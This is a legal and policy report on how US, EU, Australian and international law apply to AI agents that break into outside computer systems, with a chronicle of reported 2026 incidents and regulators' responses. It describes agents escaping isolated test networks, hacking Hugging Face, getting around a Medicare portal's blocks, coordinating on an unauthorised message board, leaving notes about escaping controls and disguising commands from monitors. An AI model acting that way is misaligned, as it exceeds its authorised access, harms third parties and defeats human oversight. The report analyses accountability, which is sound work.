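The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a "protected" computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Protected computers include almost any computer connected to the internet, and even computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. The Act also makes it a crime to cause damage, with heavier penalties if the damage is deliberate.

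Whether access was authorised is rarely the hard question when an agent has escaped. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, depending on whether the user is entitled to access the system. A police officer who had searched a database in exchange for a bribe had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database. An agent that gets into a system by exploiting a software flaw or guessing a password has no such entitlement.

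Intent is much harder to prove. Congress changed the mental element from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, so that the law would not catch people who strayed into someone else's files by mistake. A prosecutor can charge the engineers but not a software agent, and if the engineers told the agent to attack only a sealed test network, they did not intend it to enter anyone else's computers. Recklessness about the barriers would not be enough for the access offence. A prosecutor would have a far better case if the engineers watched the agent reach an outside server and let it carry on, so the case could depend more on when the first alert came than on anything the agent did.

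The Act also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least 5,000 dollars within a year, including the cost of responding to the intrusion. But they too must show an intentional violation, and Congress expressly barred claims for the negligent design of software. That bar may block a claim that is really about the developer building a poor test environment.

Such a victim could sue in civil court under ordinary liability law instead of going to a regulator. The National Law Review commentary raises the possibility of strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by an unreasonably dangerous product without proof that the company was careless. This claim would also depend on legal labels, because courts would first have to decide whether an AI agent is a product or a service, and whether lost data is the kind of harm for which a victim can recover money.

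### Personal data breach

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a security failure becomes a personal data breach if it leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, so an email address in a log file can be enough. An agent that only reads such a file without authorisation has caused a breach.

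The organisation that controls the data must notify its regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must normally tell the people affected as well. The Regulation covers organisations established in the EU, and some outside it that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

After hackers took the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate and so unlawful, but that the agency has to prove it was adequate. The Court also held that fear of future misuse can count as damage. Someone whose data an AI agent stole could therefore claim compensation before anyone had misused it, but would have to show that the fear was well founded.

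The developer's position is less clear. If the agent copied files back to the developer's computers, a regulator could argue that the developer was processing personal data without a legal basis. The developer would reply that it never decided to collect the data and that, if it is based in California, the Regulation does not cover an accident in a Californian test.

### Serious incident and systemic risk

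The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" to determine which models carry extra duties. The term describes a danger that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale. The European Commission can designate models in addition to those that pass the computation threshold, and no accident has to happen first.

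"Serious incident" describes an event. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text after the changes of July 2026. An AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
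- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An intrusion that exposes personal files might meet the third condition, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes draft official guidance under which the breach must interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. Opening a few files would probably fall short of that threshold, but stealing a whole customer database might meet it. For property, the factors in the draft include economic impact and whether the damage is permanent.

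That guidance concerns high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The draft states that it does not cover the separate duty to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The voluntary Code of Practice for those models fills part of the gap. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights, among the events that signatories should report, and gives them five days to make a first report. A developer that has signed the code would therefore find it harder to argue that a break-in was too minor to report.

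Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### The duties of governments

What counts as a failure by the state depends partly on the right at stake. *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who had shot a pupil's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state fails to protect life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life from someone else's crime and did not take reasonable measures within their powers. The Court added that this duty must not place an impossible burden on the police.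 An AI system's unexpected escape from a company's test would rarely meet this standard, because the authorities would not know about it.

In privacy cases the Court looks more at whether national law gave the victim adequate protection. It ruled against Sweden in 2013 because Swedish law had offered no remedy, criminal or civil, to a girl whose stepfather had tried to secretly film her naked. If an AI agent opened someone's file, that person could try to make a similar argument, provided that hacking law required an intent nobody had and no other claim was available. In an EU country the government would answer that data protection law already provides a remedy. The applicant must also be within the state's jurisdiction and apply within four months of the final national decision.

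States owe the duty of due diligence to one another. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, turns this rule into a test for when a state has breached the duty. The operation must come from the state's territory or from infrastructure under its control, affect another state's rights, and have serious adverse consequences. The state must also have known of the operation, or should have known, and failed to take feasible measures to stop it.

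Independent experts wrote the manual, and it binds nobody. France, Germany and Japan accept that such a duty applies online, while Britain and Israel have doubted that it is established law. Even under the manual's version, governments do not have to monitor every network for trouble in advance. The duty would matter most while an agent was still attacking and the other government was asking for it to be stopped. Once the developer has shut the agent down, the duty requires little more.

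### Labels that close a forum

Some labels stop a body from acting when it otherwise could. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", an agent sold to both an army and a bank stays within the Act for its civilian use. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions in the same article mention both systems and models. The developer of a general-purpose model sold in Europe could therefore still have duties for the model even if one system built on it is purely military.

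Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security interests, though they must still respect international law, including human rights law. The article excludes national defence from the convention altogether.

For harm during testing, the research exclusions matter more. The AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exemption covers work on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

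*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which had not been peer reviewed, examines how far these exclusions apply when a company uses its own AI without releasing it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He reads the scientific exclusion narrowly. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. To draw the line between them, he turns to the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. In AI, training a small model to study how deception arises could qualify as scientific research, but work to improve a company's products would not.

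Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous, so size alone cannot separate science from product development. Purpose is no easier to apply, because a general finding about how models learn may be used in the next commercial model. Still, a test of whether an agent can hack looks more like product development than pure science if a company runs it to decide whether to release the agent. The developer would then have to rely on the exclusion for testing before release.

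How much that exclusion covers depends on whether the model is already on sale in Europe. If it is, the company's duties for it apply throughout the model's life, even while the company tests a new agent that runs on it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later versions from the same large training run as the same model, so a version the company calls "unreleased" may still fall under the Act.

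Whether the Act covers internal use is more contentious, and Pistillo regards it as an open question. He argues that the Act can apply once a company puts an AI system into service for its own staff in the EU. He reads another recital to mean that a general-purpose model inside that system then counts as being on the market. However, the same recital exempts purely internal processes from the duties if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that has opened strangers' files has affected their rights, but a developer could argue that this was an accident and not part of the process. Pistillo also finds it unclear what use "in the Union" means, which would matter if all the staff using the agent were in California.

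That leaves a new model that has only been used in a test. The exclusion seems to cover it, unless the test took place in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check compliance. A planned trial on the live internet would fit that definition well, but an escape fits it badly because the company had planned a simulation. A regulator could reply, with some appeal, that a test with a route to the live internet was never a true simulation. But the definition is about what the company set out to do, and on balance it helps the developer.

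The convention addresses the problem more directly by excluding research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A hacking test that could reach other people's files falls within that exception even if nobody planned the escape. But the convention imposes duties only on governments, so its clearer wording gives regulators no new power over the developer.

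Even where the AI Act's exclusion applies, other laws remain in force. Article 2 requires testing to comply with the rest of EU law and leaves data protection and consumer protection rules unchanged. The US statutes on hacking and unfair practices have no general exemption for AI research. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy covers only work designed to avoid harm to the public and does not bind courts.

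### The agent intrusion under each test

Applying these legal tests to the hypothetical intrusion requires a few more facts. A Californian company is testing an agent built on an unreleased model, and has told its customers that it runs such tests in isolation. It already sells older models in Europe. Its staff instruct the agent to look for security flaws inside a closed network. Overnight, the agent escapes the network, guesses a password and enters a New York hosting company's servers in the United States, where it copies source code and opens customers' files. Some of those customers live in France and signed up through the hosting company's Paris branch. The developer's staff discover the intrusion in the morning and stop it.

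| Legal test | Element most in doubt | Body | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair practice | Whether opening files is a substantial injury if nobody lost money | Federal Trade Commission | Order to change practices |
| Deceptive practice | Whether the promise of isolated tests affected customers' choices | Federal Trade Commission | Order to change practices or claims |
| Unauthorised access, as a crime | Whether any person intended the access | US Justice Department, then a federal court | Fine or prison |
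| Unauthorised access, as a civil claim | Intent, and whether the claim is really about negligent design | Federal court, if the hosting company sues | Damages, court order |
| Personal data breach | Whether the hosting company's security was adequate | French data protection authority; courts for compensation | Orders, fines, compensation |
| Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Whether the testing exclusion applies, and whether the harm is serious enough | AI Office | Information requests, restrictions on the model, fines |
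| State's duty to protect privacy | Whether French law left the customers without a remedy | European Court of Human Rights, after the French courts | Judgment against France, compensation |
| Due diligence between states | Whether any foreign state's rights were affected | Probably none | Probably none |

A data breach is the easiest category to establish because it requires no proof of intent or large losses, but responsibility for it falls first on the hosting company. The developer has a serious argument under almost every other category. It may be most vulnerable on its promise about isolated tests. The Federal Trade Commission could compare that promise with what happened without deciding who, if anyone, "accessed" the servers.

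### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the agent took only source code, with no personal data such as names or email addresses. The French data protection authority would have no power over the case, and customers would have no privacy complaint to take to the European Court of Human Rights. The AI Office could no longer base a claim under the AI Act on data protection rights, so it would need to show serious harm to property or use the Code of Practice's wider list. The unfairness case would also be weaker, because the main victim would be a company. A deception case might still be possible, since it depends on what the developer told its customers. The hacking statute would still apply because it covers information of any kind, and the theft of code may make the hosting company's losses easier to prove.

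This variation again involves customers' files, but the developer built the agent exclusively for the US Department of Defense. The AI Act would no longer cover the agent as a system, and any remaining European duty would have to come from the underlying model. The French authority could still investigate the hosting company, because the company's duty to protect customers' data does not depend on who built the agent. American hacking law exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. An accidental attack on a hosting company would hardly qualify, but secrecy could make evidence much harder to get.

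Military involvement could also make a government responsible for the agent's own conduct. International law attributes a private party's conduct to a state if that party acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the agent had attacked servers in France, the French government could try to attribute the break-in to the United States instead of only accusing it of poor supervision. France would have to answer the objection that the American instructions covered only a closed network.

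**A victim abroad.** Finally, suppose the developer has no military customer and the hosting company is Japanese, with its servers in Japan and no business in Europe. The French authority and the Strasbourg court could no longer act. Japan's police and its data protection commission could, but they would need help from the company or from American authorities because the engineers and the logs are in California. The Federal Trade Commission can act on some injuries abroad if important conduct took place in the United States, and the hacking statute could cover the Japanese servers if their use affected American commerce.

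The AI Office's position is harder to predict. The definition of a serious incident does not expressly require the harm to happen in Europe, but a breach of Japanese privacy law is not a breach of EU law. The better argument would be that there was serious damage to property, though the doubt about the testing exclusion would remain.

Japan could also now raise due diligence with the United States. An overnight intrusion into one private company would make a weak case, particularly if the American government learned of it only after the agent had stopped. The case would be stronger if the servers held a public hospital's records, and stronger still if the attack continued after Japan had asked the American government to intervene.

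## Who acted after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside computer systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies involved. Authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia responded, mostly by asking questions. By early December, California's attorney general was the only authority known to have sued a developer over the intrusions.

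### What the agents entered

The largest known case began during a July test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had lowered the models' usual safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated. The agents reached the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face, and were active there for about two and a half days. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and no other customer content.

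Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable model in internal testing. Johnson also blames Anthropic's models for the intrusion, but Hugging Face and OpenAI attribute it to OpenAI's.

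Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked. In May, OpenAI's agents had already hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and apparently probed the company's network, according to researchers cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

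The Australian case happened first but took longer to become public. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines in an internal evaluation. When the Medicare statistics portal blocked some of its requests, the model got around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The model also wrote files to an internal server.

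According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public in late September.

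Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the autumn it also reported that a test model had submitted twenty visa applications through the US State Department's website, which was misuse of a public form rather than a break-in. Officials processed none of the applications. The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* (2026) mentions further incidents with Meta's and Google's agents but does not describe them.

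The total number of intrusions is uncertain. OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations about incidents involving its agents. It also told Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents more than eighty times during testing. When the state sued, it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Losing control of an agent does not always mean it attacked anyone, so neither figure is a count of successful break-ins.

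### The European Commission

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed the Commission on the first incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules had already applied for a year, although developers of older models had extra time to comply.

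On 29 August the AI Office used those powers for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office sent requests under Article 91, which lets the Commission require documents to check whether a provider is complying with the Act. Some requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluation, and monitoring models already on the market. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for misleading or incomplete answers.

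The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The requests described in that article cover the same safety topics as those sent in August, so it is unclear whether the AI Office had sent new requests or Virkkunen had named two of the original recipients. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing safety replies from more than thirty companies, but that number matches the training-data requests in Mondaq's account. The Commission had not announced any finding of a violation.

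Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in because it covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said had happened here. On this reading, whether the Act applies would depend on a test's effects, whereas the Act's exclusion for testing depends largely on what the company planned. OpenAI would have a serious defence if the Commission relied on this reading in a formal case. The Commission would also have to show how a break-in at a New York company had affected the European market.

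The Commission may have an easier argument about GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe at the time of the attack. However, MeriTalk quotes a letter to OpenAI saying that an unreleased internal model was involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. A case based only on GPT-5.6 Sol could leave out much of what happened.

### State attorneys general

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI took responsibility, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the break-in. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that these records included notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. According to the National Law Review, Iowa's attorney general led the group, which also asked for whistleblower protections and a halt to the testing until OpenAI could show that its controls were adequate.

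Such a letter makes it riskier for a company to delete evidence, because American courts can penalise a company that destroys records once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. It does not oblige the company to stop testing. The wording of the accusation may also matter, because consumer law applies less obviously to an internal experiment than to a product on sale. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", while OpenAI says it was still testing the model internally.

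California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing a Politico report, explains that he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding security agreement, which included an internal committee to review each model. He subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued its foundation and operating company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

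Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The law resembles section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, but it lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for a first violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

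The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of eighty incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total at 2,500 dollars per violation would be 400,000 dollars. If it counted misleading statements to customers, the total could be far larger. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted individual marketing communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about 300 million dollars in penalties.

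Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users generally, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. The claim may help him because few individuals can point to a loss from the break-ins. But he will have to persuade a court that a risk to everyone connected to the internet is serious and specific enough to count as a public nuisance. He is seeking penalties, an order to change OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of any profits from those practices.

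Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. On 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, an agent escaped again during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. Proving this would weaken any defence that the July break-in was an unforeseeable accident.

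OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to its technical reports and new safeguards. Other companies' incidents may affect what a court considers reasonable industry practice, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. When Bonta filed the claims, no court had ruled on them, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users.

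### A senator's questions

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a six-page letter on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" and cited warnings about existential risk from AI. He framed the matter as one of public safety and did not have to tie it to a particular statute.

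Hawley claimed that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. The METR assessment he cited does not establish this, because it mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley acknowledged that the assessment's scope was limited and used this to argue for a fuller investigation. His subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents around the time his deadline expired.

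### Australia's reviews and hearings

Albanese announced an urgent review when he disclosed the Medicare breach, about two weeks after OpenAI's email. The Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. Albanese also promised legal consequences, and The Paypers reports that the government would consider law enforcement and new legislation. On 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled its response.

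On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before an Australian parliamentary committee whose inquiry also covers copyright and data centres. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to appear. An Australian committee has few practical ways to compel a witness who stays in the United States. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

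This was probably the most useful evidence from the hearing, because it showed how much the government had depended on the company to come forward. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Anthropic added that it had looked for unauthorised access by its own models to Australian government systems and found none.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all eighteen recommendations of its review but did not publish the findings. The title of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) goes further than the recommendation the article quotes, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Services Australia helped to conduct the review, although it was the victim of the break-in and had contributed to the delay. Information Age has since reported on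 emails and texts showing further delays inside the government. These delays and Services Australia's role in the review give the public reason to want the findings published.

Another recommendation was to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has one for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar offence for AI agents could shift prosecutors' focus from whether anyone intended the break-in to whether the safeguards were adequate. It would probably not apply to the June incident, since criminal laws are rarely retrospective.

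### The White House and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 September Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House, where the companies signed a voluntary accord. The Indian Express reports that they promised safety systems aimed at major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the meeting produced no move towards new regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to give companies' commitments some legal force. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, points out that the agency can act if companies break them. It would likely argue deception, though a vague promise would be much harder to enforce this way than a promise to run a particular test.

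The day after the meeting, the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Accounts differ on when the inquiry began. The agency told CBS that it had launched the inquiry in the summer. The New York Post said it had been running for months, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A person familiar with the inquiry told The New York Times that the first steps came before OpenAI's July disclosure. All three could be right if the Commission started in June or early July, which would mean it was not originally responding to the news about Hugging Face.

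Reports also differ on METR's role in the investigation. Zweifel-Keegan names it as a subject alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, while the National Law Review reports that the Commission plans to seek testimony from METR's researchers. METR may therefore be only a witness, which would make sense because it had examined the agents' behaviour.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each was more than fifty pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The marketing materials could support a deception case, and the incident records could support an unfairness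 case. The FTC had not announced that either company had broken the law.

By then Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. He set it up on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a member, and describes the group as more interested in American industry leadership than in regulation.

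The Force treated the incidents as a national security matter. After Anthropic reported the visa applications, the Force declared that companies had a duty to report such incidents and repair the harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that nobody specified how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report. On 17 October Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The demand therefore seems to have been political pressure, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill might well comply.

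### Is existing law enough?

Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws. At an event on 25 September, he argued that regulators should first use product liability and consumer protection law, and he warned against letting established companies design their own regulation. He also objected to talking about agents as if they were people, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

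The comparison slightly oversimplifies the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told its models to attack targets in a test, but nobody is known to have told them to attack Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that the operation showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in such a model. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, replied in effect that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards.

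Both points can fit within consumer law, because liability there depends on how the company ran the test. So Ferguson's conclusion about liability is more convincing than his analogy.

Ferguson's earlier views may still cause him some difficulty. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the Commission's settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial and unavoidable injury. He thought that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the law and would discourage innovation. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the Commission had cancelled the Rytr order.

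The two positions are partly compatible. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product, while OpenAI was running its own test and its agents actually broke into another company. But an unfairness case would still have to meet Ferguson's strict standard for injury, and the known damage at Hugging Face was that five datasets were opened. A deception case would avoid much of this problem.

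Lawyers have stronger doubts about hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that agents do not act independently of their creators, but that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to holding those creators liable. The difficulty is intent, because in many reported incidents nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. Hawley has suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that developers can be criminally liable for what their agents do.

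The disagreement came up again before the House Oversight Committee on 2 December. Democrats promised investigations and new security rules from January. Two Democrats and a Republican had already outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to establish first where existing laws were inadequate, and cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as one that might apply. That act is probably the statute least suited to accidental intrusions.

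Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a better case for existing law at the same hearing. He pointed out that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care. Negligence and consumer law can do this without proof that anyone intended the break-in.

But these laws work best once somebody knows about the harm. The Medicare portal's operator did not know for almost three months, and general rules on careless or misleading conduct do not guarantee that a developer will tell the victim promptly. The argument for new law therefore seems stronger for incident reporting than for liability. Access to reliable records also matters because, as Ferguson himself said, "audit trails tell the real story". METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they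 ran in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although the disguises it found were small in scale.

### Bodies not known to have acted

The US Justice Department is an obvious candidate to act because it enforces the hacking statute. Trump said in September that the department would "rein things in if we have to", but no investigation or charge over the intrusions is publicly known. Prosecutors may have doubts about intent, or they may be working in secret, as they usually do before charging anyone. They generally have five years to bring federal charges, so five months of silence is weak evidence that they have decided not to prosecute.

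In Australia, neither the federal police nor the privacy commissioner is known to have opened a case about the Medicare portal. The police could plausibly investigate unauthorised access, and in October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. The privacy commissioner has weaker grounds to act without evidence that the agent reached personal information. Data protection authorities elsewhere would also have to consider whether an agent reached personal information at Hugging Face, where the two user accounts hijacked in May are perhaps a better basis for a case than the five datasets.

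Some officials openly decided against certain kinds of action. Ferguson rejected new legislation for now, and the Commission official in Brussels ruled out applying the AI Act to tests that stay contained. Neither decision prevents an investigation of the break-ins.

In the table, speed is the number of days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July to the step named. For Australia, the count starts from its email of 10 September.

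| Forum | Legal label | Speed | Power used or available | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Public safety | 14 days to letter | Demand to preserve records and halt tests | No joint lawsuit known |
| European Commission | Duties of general-purpose model providers | 39 days to first requests | Binding information requests | No announced finding of a violation |
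| Senate subcommittee | Public safety | 50 days to letter | Request for documents, hearing | Proposal to extend the hacking statute |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | National security | 75 days to creation | Advice to the president, political pressure | Recommendations due in early February |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive practices | 85 days to formal demands; inquiry began earlier | Compulsory demands for documents | No announced finding of a violation |
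| California's attorney general | Unfair competition, public nuisance | 118 days to lawsuit | Subpoena, lawsuit | No ruling known |
| House Oversight Committee | Adequacy of existing law | 134 days to hearing | Hearing | More investigations and bills planned |
| Australian government review | Cyber incident | About 14 days to announcement | Forensic investigation, policy review | Eighteen recommendations accepted, findings unpublished |
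| Australian parliamentary committee | AI policy | 26 days to hearing | Public questioning | Apology, and company support for mandatory reporting |
| US Justice Department | Unauthorised access | No public step known | Prosecution | Silence, with no announced decision |
| Australian Federal Police | Unauthorised access | No public step known | Criminal investigation | Silence, with no announced decision |
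| Australian privacy commissioner | Misuse of personal information | No public step known | Privacy investigation | Silence; no personal information known to be affected |

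## Who acted over the sexualised images that Grok made of real people?

People could often see that the chatbot Grok had digitally undressed them, because the images appeared publicly under their own photographs. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, had already released it, so the company could not say that the harm happened during a test. Authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States responded within weeks, mostly under laws on online platforms, personal data and sexual images. The British and EU cases under platform law were still undecided in early December 2026.

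### What Grok produced and what X changed

Grok has its own app and website, and it also answers requests on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, relaying the news agency AFP, reports that Grok gained an "edit image" button just before Christmas 2025. Users could alter any picture on the platform, and some had Grok remove people's clothes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that users had Grok put children in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

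AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits platforms, tried to measure the scale by studying 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Of these, 81 per cent showed people who looked like women and 2 per cent people who looked 18 or younger. A Google AI model estimated the ages, so the last figure is rough, and it includes some young adults.

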